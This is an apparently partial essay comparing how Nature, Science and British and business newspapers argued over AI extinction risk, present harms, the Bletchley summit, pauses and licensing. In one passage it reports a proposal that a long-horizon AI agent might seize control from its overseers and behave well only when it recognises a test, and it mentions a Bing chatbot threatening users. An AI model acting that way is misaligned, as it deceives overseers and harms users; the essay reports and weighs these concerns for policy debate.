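These writers make at least four separate claims: that present harms are more certain, or nearer, than future ones; that talk about extinction takes attention away from present harms; that such talk serves the AI companies; and that it leaves too few people deciding which risks matter. Ball was still making the third claim in the British monthly Prospect in autumn 2026. A reader can accept any of these claims and reject the others, which is one reason the two sides have often failed to address each other's arguments.

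### Price and Connelly on icebergs and O-rings

The most direct reply to Nature came within a month, in July 2023. In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) urged the journal to reconsider. The philosopher Huw Price had been academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and the historian Matthew Connelly was running it at the time.

Critics objected that people can worry about present and future harms at once. They also argued that the two are connected, because if addictive algorithms are damaging people's mental health, society will be worse at handling every other threat.

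Another objection is about how to manage risk. Price and Connelly start from a rule they find everywhere "from aviation to zoo-keeping," that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Hospitals follow this rule when they give heart tests to many healthy people with mild chest pain, because sending one heart-attack patient home is much worse than wasting a test. Criminal courts err in the other direction and let some guilty people go, because a wrongful conviction is the worse mistake. In both cases, the burden of proof depends on how bad each kind of error would be.

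A new risk has no record of past failures to learn from, so they suggest listening to experts, expecting the advice to be unwelcome, and watching for people who have their own reasons to discredit it. Their example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986, killing seven people. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster seals known as O-rings, had warned about the seals six months earlier. The night before the launch, they argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. Thiokol's managers agreed at first, but gave way after a NASA official said he was "appalled" by their recommendation.

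Price and Connelly admit that the comparison is imperfect. The Thiokol engineers had designed the part that failed, whereas nobody has built the kind of AI that would threaten everyone. NASA also had committees whose job was to weigh the warning, and AI had no such institutions in 2023. They therefore conclude that the responsibility falls for now on other bodies that influence the discussion, including Nature. They argue that the journal couldn't have had the expertise to rule the danger out, "let alone at the level of certainty that would be required".

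Price (2024) reduced the rule to the slogan in the title of *Big bang, low bar*, a solo version in Royal Society Open Science. He also answered two objections. To the objection that nobody has objective probabilities for AI, he replied that the Challenger engineers had no large trials to go on either, and that any decision under uncertainty has to use rough expert judgments. The second objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if a big enough disaster justifies acting on any tiny probability, people could never do anything. Price conceded the point in general but said that it doesn't apply here, because the probabilities that experts have claimed for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

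Price takes commercial aviation's accident rate as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, that is roughly one accident in ten million flights. It's unclear whether the AI equivalent of a flight is one model, one year, or the whole period in which people build superintelligence. If it is a year, a one-in-ten-million chance of killing eight billion people comes to 800 expected deaths, fewer than the world's roads cause in a day. At a 1 percent chance, the figure is 80 million. So a risk just over Price's limit may deserve a few researchers and no more, while one at the level many AI researchers have estimated would deserve far more. Editors can use his rule to identify risks they can't dismiss, but not to decide how much front-page space each should get.

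The headline of Nature's editorial and its use of the word "fearmongering" amount to dismissal, and Price is right that an editorial that offered no estimate of the danger should not have told people to stop discussing it. But Nature's editors could withdraw both the headline and the word and still argue that governments were giving the subject too much attention.

Price also never really addresses the claim about rivalry. He quotes it as evidence that the editors were impugning scientists' motives, which they were, but it is also a claim about consequences. His argument about the burden of proof assumes that a false alarm does much less harm than a missed catastrophe. If Nature's editors were right that doomsday talk makes governments race, a false alarm would be dangerous in itself. But the editors didn't show that it does, and the fear of being beaten to a powerful technology may well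 be enough to start a race without any talk of extinction.

In one of his guidelines, Price tells readers to be alert to people with interests at stake. This applies to him too, since an institute that studies existential risk has an interest in the subject being taken seriously. But his reasoning doesn't depend on his job, and neither does the reasoning of the scientists whose motives Nature questioned.

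### Brauner and Chan on shared causes

In August, TIME printed a guest essay by two academics who had helped write the extinction statement and collect its signatures. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, noted that most signatories were, like them, academics who didn't work for industry. The complaint they heard most often was that the statement distracted from present harms. They disagreed because they thought present and future harms have the same causes.

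Brauner and Chan trace both present and future harms from AI to two causes. The first is that nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably behave as intended. Their example is an American health system's algorithm that was meant to direct care to the patients who needed it most. It used past spending as a measure of need, and discriminated against Black patients because hospitals had spent less on them. The second cause is competition without much accountability. They cite Microsoft, which rushed out a Bing chatbot that threatened and insulted users, and the Dutch tax authority, which adopted AI-based risk profiles in the name of efficiency and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, pushing them into poverty. Brauner and Chan argue that with more capable systems, the same weaknesses could put AI in control of economies and armies and leave people marginalized or dead.

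From these causes they derive four measures:

- public oversight of computing power and data, so that governments know when someone is using large amounts of computing power, and for what;
- independent audits of AI laboratories, with a standards body at home and an international one to set universal rules;
- meaningful human oversight of critical decisions, and no lethal autonomous weapons;
- less spending on making AI smarter and more on making it safe, including public money for researchers outside the companies.

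The claim that present harms and extinction risk share causes fits some of these cases better than others. The health system could have fixed the algorithm by choosing a better measure of medical need, but that kind of fix would not address Brauner and Chan's worry about a machine that pursues its own goal and might resist being fixed. The Dutch scandal was not obviously a failure to make software do what its owners wanted either, because officials wanted to catch fraud cheaply and had nobody to stop them. Brauner and Chan acknowledge that work on current harms "sometimes differs" from work on extinction.

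Nature and the people it accused of fearmongering disagreed about what to fear, but they agreed on much of what governments should do. The audits those people wanted are close to what Nature's editors had requested six weeks earlier, when they called for companies to submit test data to independent regulators. An auditor with access to a laboratory can check an AI system both for racial bias and for the ability to copy itself.

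### Whether attention is a fixed sum

Brauner and Chan's case would be weaker if every hour spent on extinction meant an hour less for discrimination. Some versions of the present-harms argument don't depend on that trade-off. Nature's claim about rivalry concerns what governments do once they believe in an all-powerful machine, so it could be true even if people had unlimited attention. The claim that too few people are deciding assumes that places in the discussion are scarce, but organizers can add more. The trade-off does matter for the headline and for the editors' charge that extinction talk is a magician's "sleight of hand" that draws attention from the real issue. That charge can be true only if attention to one danger reduces attention to the other.

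Although attention is limited, extra attention to future AI risks doesn't necessarily come from attention to present harms. A reader who becomes frightened of superintelligence may spend less time following football or worrying about pandemics, and may also begin to notice what AI is doing to job applicants.

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines with opening lines about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms, or its benefits, while a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various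 outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

The existential headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't reliably lower concern about other harms. In the first study, people who read them became slightly more convinced that AI could do immediate harm (0.18 points). In the third, the rise was smaller and was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. One result suggested that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms. In the second study, their readers rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, this difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and there was no such drop in the third study, which had 4,800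 participants. Participants in all groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

In the University of Zurich's announcement, Gilardi said, "The public discourse shouldn't be 'either-or'." *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post written in response, cites the finding as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

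That is too strong. A rating scale lets people give everything a nine, so it is poorly suited to detecting a trade-off. Hoes and Gilardi also asked for rankings in the earlier studies, which force a choice, but they based their conclusion on the ratings. More importantly, Nature's complaint was mainly about people who set agendas. A minister with one speech to give, or a committee with one morning for witnesses, faces a limit that a survey participant doesn't. The experiments are good evidence that alarming headlines don't make ordinary readers forget about bias and lost jobs, at least in the few minutes after reading them.

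The evidence about the people who set agendas is thinner, but it points the same way. President Biden's executive order on AI, in October 2023, came after half a year of talk about extinction and still dealt with discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs. Two days later, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work mostly on present harms. Nobody can know whether either would have gone further if there had been less talk about extinction, but both are evidence against the expectation that the extinction statement would push present harms off the agenda.

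### Signed editorials and policy papers in Science

Unlike Nature, its American rival Science publishes editorials under their writers' names. Its standing policy is that they express those writers' views and not those of its publisher, the American Association for the Advancement of Science. They are closer to columns or guest essays than to a newspaper's editorials, so comparing them with Nature's editorials does not show how the two journals' positions differ.

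In July 2023 *Science* ran "AI safety on whose terms?" by Seth Lazar, a philosopher who co-wrote the fast.ai post, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office who had led work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar writes that the two opposed a narrowly technical approach to safety and wanted more "sociotechnical" work, which studies an AI system together with the society that uses it. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* lists their article first in its reading list on the idea. The health algorithm is an example of why they wanted such work. An engineer could have checked that it predicted spending accurately and passed it as safe, because the problem lay in how American hospitals had been spending money.

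Lazar and Nelson share Nature's worry about who decides, but they are more constructive: they want more people involved in defining "safety", rather than wanting anyone to stop talking. In 2024, Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* reported a complaint about broadening the term from Mike Solana, a vice president at the venture-capital firm Founders Fund. He said that preventing human extinction had nothing to do with whether an image generator draws enough women in headscarves, and he thought diversity campaigners were deliberately confusing the two. His example caricatures what Nelson and others study, but he had noticed a real problem, which is that when one word covers both subjects, people who dislike one will start to distrust the other.

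Within a year Science had also published two papers about extreme risk, both in its Policy Forum, where outside experts make proposals. In April 2024 Michael Cohen and four colleagues argued that a capable enough AI agent trained to plan over long periods could gain by taking control from its overseers, and could behave well whenever it recognized a test. Because testing such a system would be either dangerous or uninformative, they wanted governments to stop developers from building it. In May, Yoshua Bengio and 24 co-authors asked companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. They wanted governments to be ready to license the most capable models, and to halt development if the models showed alarming abilities.

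Science had printed three texts by three sets of contributors, and none of them committed the journal to a position, so these papers don't show that it had moved from Lazar and Nelson's side to the other. Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield worked on both policy papers, so the two aren't independent of each other. Publication shows that the editors thought a ban on certain AI agents was a serious enough proposal for scientists to read. Nature's editors had not been willing to take talk of extinction that seriously the summer before.

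The longer paper, by Bengio's group, also lists social injustice, surveillance and mass manipulation alongside the loss of human control, and proposes one set of institutions for all of them. Brauner and Chan, one of whom co-wrote the paper, had recommended this approach in TIME.

### Nature since 2023

Nature's later articles are less scornful. *China is leading the world on AI governance*, from 2025, backed a Chinese proposal for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization to coordinate regulation. A summary of the article lists inequality, crime and misinformation among AI's potential harms and mentions that some researchers warn of existential risk, without suggesting that one concern distracts from the others. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, criticized the article and called it an "op-ed". That term is often used for editorials too, so it doesn't settle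 whether the article spoke for the journal.

*This must be the year the world comes together on AI safety* (2026) is more likely to represent Nature's own view, because it filled page 7 of an issue at the start of the year, in the front pages where the journal puts its editorials. It opens with a count of new laws, at least 30 around the world in 2023 and another 40 in 2024, and expects many countries to pass more. The headline also endorses "AI safety", a phrase that in 2023 was used mostly by the people Nature was telling to be quiet.

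This looks more like a change of tone than of position. Nature's editors wanted binding rules in 2023, and a call for the world to cooperate on safety follows easily from that. The call doesn't answer Price's complaint that they had dismissed a risk they weren't able to assess. But the journal now has a better remedy for national rivalry. Its editors hoped in 2023 to calm the competition between countries by getting people to stop talking about doomsday, whereas by 2026 the journal was asking those countries to talk to one another.

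## British newspapers and the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park

Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, held the British AI summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the country house north of London where Alan Turing and his colleagues broke German codes during the Second World War. Nature's editors had wanted critics of AI invited. Sunak took catastrophic risk seriously and shared some of the fears behind the extinction statement, but he wasn't planning a law. British papers therefore had to judge a government that meant to handle the risk mostly by voluntary agreement.

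Sunak (2023) had explained this approach a week earlier in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*. He said that people might lose control of AI completely in the most extreme and unlikely cases, but that nobody needed to lose sleep over this yet. He would not "rush to regulate" because he doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't fully understand.

### The summit and its results

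About 100 politicians, company heads and academics attended the summit, which was about frontier AI. According to GZERO Media (2023), they included the American vice president, Kamala Harris, the United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres, and a Chinese vice minister, Wu Zhaohui. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also attended. The BBC's *Can Rishi Sunak’s big summit save us from AI nightmare?* called the risks on the agenda "pretty extreme".

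Expectations were low. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) predicted that the meeting would not create international rules but could be an important first step. It had four main results:

- In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed that frontier AI could do "catastrophic" harm, the word in the headline of a news report by Satariano and Specia, in *Global leaders warn AI could cause ‘catastrophic’ harm*. They promised to study the risks together but took on no specific duties.
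- Eleven governments, counting the EU as one, and eight companies agreed to work together on testing new models. The companies included Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, according to *Has UK cracked code on AI safety* (2023). China didn't sign.
- Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to do such testing, with partnerships with Singapore and a new American institute.
- The governments also backed an expert panel on the risks, as Kinnard (2023), in *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*, reported.

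Sunak didn't want companies to be the only judges of their own products. But the testing agreement was voluntary, so a company that refused to hand over a model would face no penalty. Sunak told reporters that "binding requirements" would probably be necessary at some point, after more testing.

### Whether extinction was the right subject

Some specialists thought Sunak had chosen the wrong theme. In the Cyprus Mail's *Britain aims for global leadership role with AI safety summit* (2023), Stephanie Hare, a writer on technology ethics, said most people she spoke to were "baffled" by it. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, Gill of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, noted complaints about a "doom-laden focus" but thought Sunak deserved credit for trying.

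The Independent's editors praised the summit but played down its theme. In *The AI summit was a good first step* (2023), an editorial published on the evening of 2 November, they called the meeting "a remarkable achievement" and compared it with the treaties the nuclear powers made after the Second World War to limit weapons tests. They accepted that AI carried huge risks for the future, but saw "no need at present to obsess about Matrix or Terminator-style futures". They were more worried about the coming general election, the first in Britain to face deepfakes and sophisticated false news made with AI.

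The nuclear comparison doesn't fit that advice well, because governments negotiated the test treaties after thinking hard about a catastrophe that hadn't happened, which is what the editors told readers not to do about AI. The treaties also bound their signatories, while the editors called the declaration "a vague set of principles". The argument about elections is stronger, since the date was close and Parliament could act before it. But deepfakes played little visible part in the July 2024 election, which suggests that near and familiar dangers aren't necessarily easier to predict.

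On 7 April, soon after the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, The Guardian (2023) argued in an editorial that the focus on an apocalypse overlooked damage already under way, including entrenched discrimination. The newspaper sounded more alarmed by the week of the summit, when it called the threat too grave for Sunak's light-touch approach. Both editorials called for government regulation, so its view of the danger seems to have changed more than its policy position.

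The Economist appears to have been the most skeptical. Sumability's *Experts Urge Caution on AI Safety Rules to Avoid Stifling Innovation* summarizes an article headlined "Governments must not rush into policing AI" without naming the outlet. The article is very probably The Economist's leader of late October 2023. According to the summary, it argued that extreme risks such as AI-powered weapons and cyberattacks were still theoretical and poorly understood, so governments should study them before making rules or founding institutions. It called for bodies like the OECD, a research and policy organization for mostly rich countries, to work together on that research.

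The Economist's claim is about the state of the evidence, whereas The Independent's was about priorities. Someone who thinks a risk is poorly understood has good reason to hold a summit on it, even if they have no reason yet to pass a law. The Economist's skepticism about extreme risks is therefore a weaker objection to Sunak's choice of theme than it first seems.

The Times printed a milder complaint on 7 November, in a guest article from the consultancy Capital Economics. The consultancy's version, *Sunak’s summit focus on AI’s risks shouldn’t detract from its economic potential* (2023), criticizes the habit of describing AI's effects "in apocalyptic terms".

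### Whether Britain should legislate

The Economist's position on regulation was close to Sunak's, even in its wording. Sunak refused to rush to regulate, and the newspaper's leader told governments not to rush. The Economist proposed a voluntary code under which companies would share how they manage risks. It thought rules might eventually resemble those for nuclear technology and bioengineering, but would take time to work out. It warned that hasty rules could protect the biggest companies from competition and constrain open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt.

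*The world wants to regulate AI, but does not quite know how* (2023), a news report in the same week's issue of The Economist, gives a practical reason for waiting. The report, which ran in the Business section and was not a leader, explains that regulators would need tests of how dangerous a model is, and that designing them was "more art than science". Without reliable tests, nobody could check whether a company was obeying a safety limit.

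That is a good argument against setting detailed limits in 2023, but not against every law. Parliament could have required companies to open new models to inspectors without first deciding which dangers were real, and the inspections would have helped it find out. The difficulty of testing also counts against a voluntary code, since outsiders can't easily check whether companies keep their promises.

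The Guardian's demand that Britain match Washington and Brussels had a stronger basis in the American case, because President Biden had signed an executive order on AI two days before the summit. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the federal government. The EU was still negotiating its AI Act, so the Guardian was holding Sunak to the standard of an unfinished law. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, more easily than a British government could have undone an act of Parliament.

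The Independent called for legislation only to protect elections, and wanted it included in the King's Speech, in which the government lists its planned laws. It complained that existing regulators were doing little about abuses of AI that were already apparent. For frontier AI, it was content with international cooperation. It liked the government's idea of a global AI agency based in Britain but thought the plan too ambitious for now.

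*AI needs superintelligent regulation*, an article from that June, makes a business case for regulating AI quickly. It is probably a Financial Times editorial, but Today in the Markets reposted it without naming the paper. The article says it would be a tragedy if a backlash deprived people of AI's benefits in medicine, science and energy. It says the backlash grows as people misuse AI to discriminate, spread disinformation and commit fraud, so governments should act fast. It sees little point in a pause unless governments first make clearer how they will govern the technology. While The Economist's leader treated early regulation as a threat to innovation, this article argues that innovation needs rules because the public might otherwise turn against it.

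### Sunak and the companies

Sunak ended the summit by interviewing Elon Musk. In the left-leaning New Statesman, the columnist Hayward (2023) called Musk a "self-appointed messiah". He described Sunak's strategy as using light regulation and public investment to attract the European headquarters of large AI companies. Hayward thought voters were more cautious than the prime minister and closer to the Labour opposition, which preferred regulation.

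The Independent treated the interview as a fitting end to the summit and quoted two of Musk's remarks with approval. It argued that treating Big Tech as a partner rather than an enemy was "the only practical way" to steer such powerful global corporations. In 2023 the companies did have the models and most of the people who understood them. But a government can work with an industry and still have the power to punish it, as aviation regulators do, and The Independent didn't say what Britain should do if a partner stopped cooperating.

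The Guardian's editors had accused Sunak of timidity, not of being too friendly with executives. The Economist's Business report, *Of evils and evals*, noted that Microsoft, Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic were all lobbying for regulation, so it isn't quite accurate to say that the industry wanted to escape regulation and Sunak obliged. But the companies wanted regulation to be narrow and to cover only extreme risks. A summit on extreme risks therefore suited them well, whatever Sunak's reasons for choosing the theme.

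### China's invitation

MoneyWeek's *The jury's out on the AI summit at Bletchley Park* reported that some Conservatives and American politicians objected to inviting China. Sunak answered that no serious strategy could leave out one of the world's leading AI powers. The two publications that addressed the question most directly agreed with him. The Independent's editors called the declaration a breakthrough partly because China signed it. The Economist's reporters wrote that the EU and America were "cross" about the invitation, but that no system of rules could be truly global without China. They suspected that China's government cared less about protecting humanity than about protecting the Communist Party.

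China's signature was valuable because it put both leading AI powers on record as accepting that the technology could cause a catastrophe, but China gave up very little by signing. The summit's one practical arrangement, on testing, covered only America's allies and companies that had chosen to join, so China had no part in it, even though critics had failed to keep China off the guest list. Supporters of the invitation still had no evidence that China would accept a restriction.

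Officials in Washington were not very interested in sharing control either. In a signed column for the Financial Times, reposted by Today in the Markets, the founder of the start-up news site Sifted quoted Harris as saying at the signing of Biden's order that "America is a global leader" and that American companies led the world in innovation. The columnist took this to mean that the United States intended to write its own rules. If so, common rules would have been hard to agree on even at a summit without China.

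### Political leaning

The editorials of 2023 only partly fit a political divide in which conservative papers defended Sunak and left-leaning papers attacked him.

| Editorial | Is catastrophe credible? | Who should act, and at what level? | Pause or slowdown? | Binding rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Guardian, summit week | Yes, judging by the headline | The British government, matching Washington and Brussels | Doesn't ask for one | Yes, but without details |
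| The Independent, 2 November | Huge future risks, but no reason to dwell on them yet | Governments and companies together, internationally; Parliament on elections | Doesn't ask for one | For elections |
| The Economist (probable), late October | Theoretical so far | International research bodies; companies under a shared code | Doesn't ask for one | Later, after more study |
| Financial Times (probable), June | Dwells on discrimination, disinformation and fraud | Governments | Little point without clearer governance | Yes, soon |

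The Guardian, on the left, was the most hostile to Sunak's approach, but his warmest praise came from The Independent, a liberal paper with no particular loyalty to the Conservatives. The Economist, which usually trusts markets, was the least eager for rules. Loyalty to Sunak had little to do with its caution, since it backed Labour at the next election. The Financial Times is equally friendly to business, but the article that is probably its editorial called for governments to act quickly.

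A paper's view of markets seems to explain its attitude to regulation better than its party sympathies do, but neither explains its view of the danger very well. The sample is small, though, and its coverage of right-leaning papers is the weakest. Editorials from The Times and The Telegraph, the two main conservative broadsheets, would test the pattern better, but neither paper's position is known here, nor is that of The Observer, then The Guardian's Sunday sister paper.

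The Spectator, a conservative weekly, raised the possibility of "an uncontrollable, possibly existential threat" in its 10 June 2023 editorial, *Don’t stifle AI*. Its language was more alarming than The Independent's, but it also complained that leaders in Brussels, Washington and London had gone from complacency to panic. The headline shows that its editors feared panic more than complacency.

The Spectator then printed a signed article on the other side in the week before the summit, *Mind games* (Phillips, 2023), which argued that the state must regulate AI. Phillips had worked in Downing Street under Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser. He wrote that AI researchers had privately told his team they were much closer to superintelligence than people were saying in public, and that some were frightened by their own work. His article shows that the fear of superintelligence had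 reached the Conservative side of politics before the summit, and that conservatives who shared it could disagree about regulation.

Outside Britain, The Irish Times (2023) said in an editorial on 8 November that Sunak had "for once" enjoyed some good press. Its editors thought legislators were struggling to keep up with AI and called international cooperation vital. Gill judged in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* that Sunak could point to real successes but that the public was unlikely to notice them.

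### British policy after Sunak, and The Spectator in 2026

Sunak lost the election of July 2024. The new Labour government promised a law covering the most powerful models, but its early energy went into growth. In January 2025 its technology minister, Peter Kyle, introduced an AI Opportunities Action Plan, and the following month the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The international mood had changed too. At the next big AI summit, in Paris that February, governments replaced Bletchley's caution with "boosterism", in the judgment of RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*

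The promised law had still not appeared when The Spectator returned to the subject on 7 February 2026 with a leading article, *How to fight the AI revolution* (2026). It called AI the most consequential technological development since the splitting of the atom. Its list of dangers came from an essay Dario Amodei had published the month before, which warned of AI systems that attack humanity, people who use AI to make weapons of mass destruction, total surveillance and very rapid job losses. The editors thought some of these were more likely than others but did not say which, and they compared Amodei to Victor Frankenstein warning the villagers about his own creation.

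The editors wrote that ministers showed little sign of thinking seriously about any of this, and treated AI as an easy way to promise savings in government departments. They thought Britain was particularly exposed because so many of its people work in fields, like law and accountancy, that AI could rapidly automate. They wanted AI infrastructure built faster so that British companies could compete with foreign ones. They rejected "a moratorium on technology" and accused the EU of taxing and regulating AI "into oblivion".

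The editors argued against stopping on the grounds that Western democracies "have no choice" but to develop AI before China or other hostile states, just as the Manhattan Project raced to build an atomic bomb before the Nazis. The comparison is more awkward than they seem to realize, because it shows that a dangerous project started out of fear of a rival can continue after the reason for that fear is gone. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb, and the Americans carried on.

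The argument is also a poor guide to British policy because Britain, as the editors admit, has no technology companies to match those of America or China. British data centers might protect jobs and income, but they would have little effect on which country builds superintelligence first. The editors recall Bletchley Park with pride but don't mention that China signed the declaration there. That signature is at least a reason to ask whether China would accept limits on AI before concluding that there is no choice, though it didn't prove that China would.

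Near the end, the editors write that "fearing AI is a misunderstanding", since the risk comes less from the models than from the people deploying them. This doesn't answer Amodei's warning about systems that attack people on their own. It also points toward stricter rules for the people deploying AI, but the leader proposes none, even though it condemns Silicon Valley for "pursuing advancement without responsibility". In 2023 the weekly had worried that governments would panic. By 2026 it complained that ministers weren't paying attention, but it still trusted them more to build than to regulate.

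The Spectator made only one recommendation about personnel, which was that Keir Starmer, the Labour prime minister, should give Sunak a role, since no one in British public life was more engaged with AI. It didn't mention that Sunak had become an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025. He had said he would give his pay to charity, so money was probably not the problem. But the jobs made the old complaint that he was too close to the companies much easier to make, and readers needed to know about the jobs to judge the proposal.

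## The Economist, the Financial Times, Bloomberg and The Wall Street Journal on AI rules

Business publications began arguing about AI rules in April 2023, seven months before the Bletchley Park summit. They judged each proposal mainly by what it would cost and who would gain from it. Three proposals recurred: a pause in AI development, licensing and mandatory safety rules. Under licensing, a company would need the government's permission before training or releasing an AI model. Mandatory safety rules would not require permission, but would penalize a company that failed to meet requirements such as testing its models or admitting inspectors.

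Within a month of the Future of Life Institute's letter, The Economist and Bloomberg gave their views on an AI pause. The Financial Times probably did so a few weeks later. The Wall Street Journal's editorial board is much harder to place.

### Three answers to the pause letter

Bloomberg's editors responded on 6 April 2023 to the letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Bloomberg Opinion's *An AI 'Pause' Would Be a Disaster for Innovation* (2023) is unsigned, but Technology Liberation Front's *On Pausing AI* (2023), a blog post by a researcher whose work the editorial links to, credits it to "the Bloomberg editors". They took the signatories' concerns seriously and thought a six-month pause would have little effect, harmful or otherwise, but they worried that it would grow into a general opposition to progress. As evidence, they cited the rest of the letter, which called for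 new regulators, auditing and certification, and said that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable.

The editors called this "a formula for outright stagnation", because no one can be fully confident that a technology will have only positive effects. But the sentence they criticized required neither full confidence nor purely positive effects. A regulator can be confident that a vaccine does more good than harm while knowing that it will make a few people ill. The editors would have had better grounds to object to the request, in another passage, for systems that are "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a standard few new technologies could meet at the start.

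The Economist's first leader on the subject, "How to worry wisely about AI", followed in the issue of 22 April. (It is reprinted with a news report from the same issue in The Economist's *How GPT models could go wrong* (2023).) The Economist wrote that scenarios of mass death "should not be dismissed". It cited the 2022 survey of AI researchers in which the median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 5 percent, while a quarter put it at zero. But it thought such scenarios relied on a lot of guesswork and often assumed that a future AI would have unlimited energy, money and computing power, which people could refuse it. It also wrote that experts tend to overstate the risks in their own field, and that Elon Musk, who was starting an AI company, had an interest in his rivals stopping work. It concluded that heavy regulation or a pause would be an "over-reaction",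 and that a pause would also be unenforceable.

The news report supports the remark about experts with a study by Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock, who compared the forecasts of AI experts with those of "superforecasters", people with a strong record in prediction. The median expert put the chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 at 3.9 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The comparison doesn't show which group was wrong. Even the lower estimate, applied to eight billion people, amounts to about 30 million expected deaths.

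The third answer was "AI needs superintelligent regulation", probably a Financial Times editorial, which Today in the Markets reposted. AllSides, a site that compares news coverage, listed it on 17 May 2023, so it dates from mid-May rather than June. It argued that a pause is pointless without clearer rules, which was a milder complaint than the other two. Supporters of the pause letter could have agreed, because the letter also asked for new regulators.

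The Economist called a pause unenforceable without giving a reason, and in April 2023 this was less obvious than its editors implied. Bloomberg's editors had just written that all the leading AI efforts were American. If so, one government could have stopped them, though it would probably have needed an act of Congress. Training a model beyond GPT-4 took thousands of specialized chips in large data centers, which American inspectors could have found. The objection is much stronger now that Chinese companies are close behind. In June 2026, Anthropic suggested that a slowdown might help societies cope with AI, but said that other developers around the world would have to agree to it and that there would have to be a way to enforce it, according to Bloomberg's news report *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026).

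### What a delay would cost

The economic case against a pause is that people miss out on AI's benefits for every month they wait. Bloomberg's editors relied on this argument more than the other publications did. They expected advances in medicine, climate science, education and manufacturing, and wrote that AI might be contributing more than $15 trillion to the global economy by 2030.

As a rough test, suppose AI would be worth that $15 trillion a year by 2030, and a six-month pause delayed all its benefits by six months. By the end of 2030 the world would have lost about half a year's worth, or $7.5 trillion, a little under $1,000 for each person alive. This is a high estimate of the cost, because the letter would still have allowed companies to sell GPT-4 and anything weaker.

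If a life is worth $1 million, far less than American agencies assume when they assess safety rules, eight billion lives are worth $8,000 trillion. The pause would then pay for itself if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 0.1 percentage points. It might not have done even that, because researchers had only vague ideas about how to use the six months, and the companies could have spent them preparing to train faster afterwards.

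Bloomberg's editors doubted that a six-month pause would slow AI much. A pause that barely delays AI also barely delays its benefits, so the $15 trillion does little to support their case unless the pause lasts for years. Their argument therefore depends on a short pause turning into a long one, and their only evidence that it would was the letter's other demands. Governments sometimes extend temporary measures, but they also let many lapse, particularly when a large industry lobbies for that.

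### Licences, new companies and capture

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should consider a new agency to license AI "above a certain threshold". Some experts applauded the idea and others scorned it, according to AIwire's *Altman's Suggestion for AI Licenses Draws Mixed Response* (2023). The scorn had an economic basis, since a licensing requirement is easiest to meet for companies that already have lawyers, money and a product on sale.

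The probable Financial Times editorial of the same week also supported a kind of licence, but only for algorithms used in a few life-and-death areas, such as healthcare, the courts and the armed forces. These would need approval in advance, as new medicines do from America's Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A hospital couldn't use an unapproved system to diagnose patients, but OpenAI could still train and release GPT-5 without approval. The plan would reduce harm from AI in those areas but do almost nothing to stop a general model from helping someone build a weapon, because a criminal wouldn't apply for approval.

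For consumer products such as self-driving cars, the same article recommended what it called "governance by accident". In aviation, once investigators find a fault, the authorities can order every manufacturer and airline to fix it, and flying has become very safe as a result. The method works because crashes are rare, limited in scale and followed by an investigation, and it suits driverless cars well for the same reasons. It is the wrong method for accidents too large to risk even once, and the article doesn't suggest another for those.

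Critics of licensing make two arguments about competition, the first of which concerns cost. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, published in May 2026 by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI can absorb the cost of getting a model approved much more easily than a start-up can. If approval cost $20 million, it would add 1 percent to the costs of a company that spends $2 billion on training a model, but would double the costs of a start-up that spends $20 million.

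A threshold largely solves this problem. If only models that cost more than, say, $500 million to train need a licence, the start-up pays nothing. Altman's proposal had a threshold, and Stanford CISAC's *It's time for limited, mandatory testing for AI* proposes one that would limit compulsory tests to the largest models. But better methods keep making small models more capable, so a threshold that spares start-ups this year may exempt a dangerous model in a few years. If regulators lower the threshold to keep up, the rules will apply to start-ups too.

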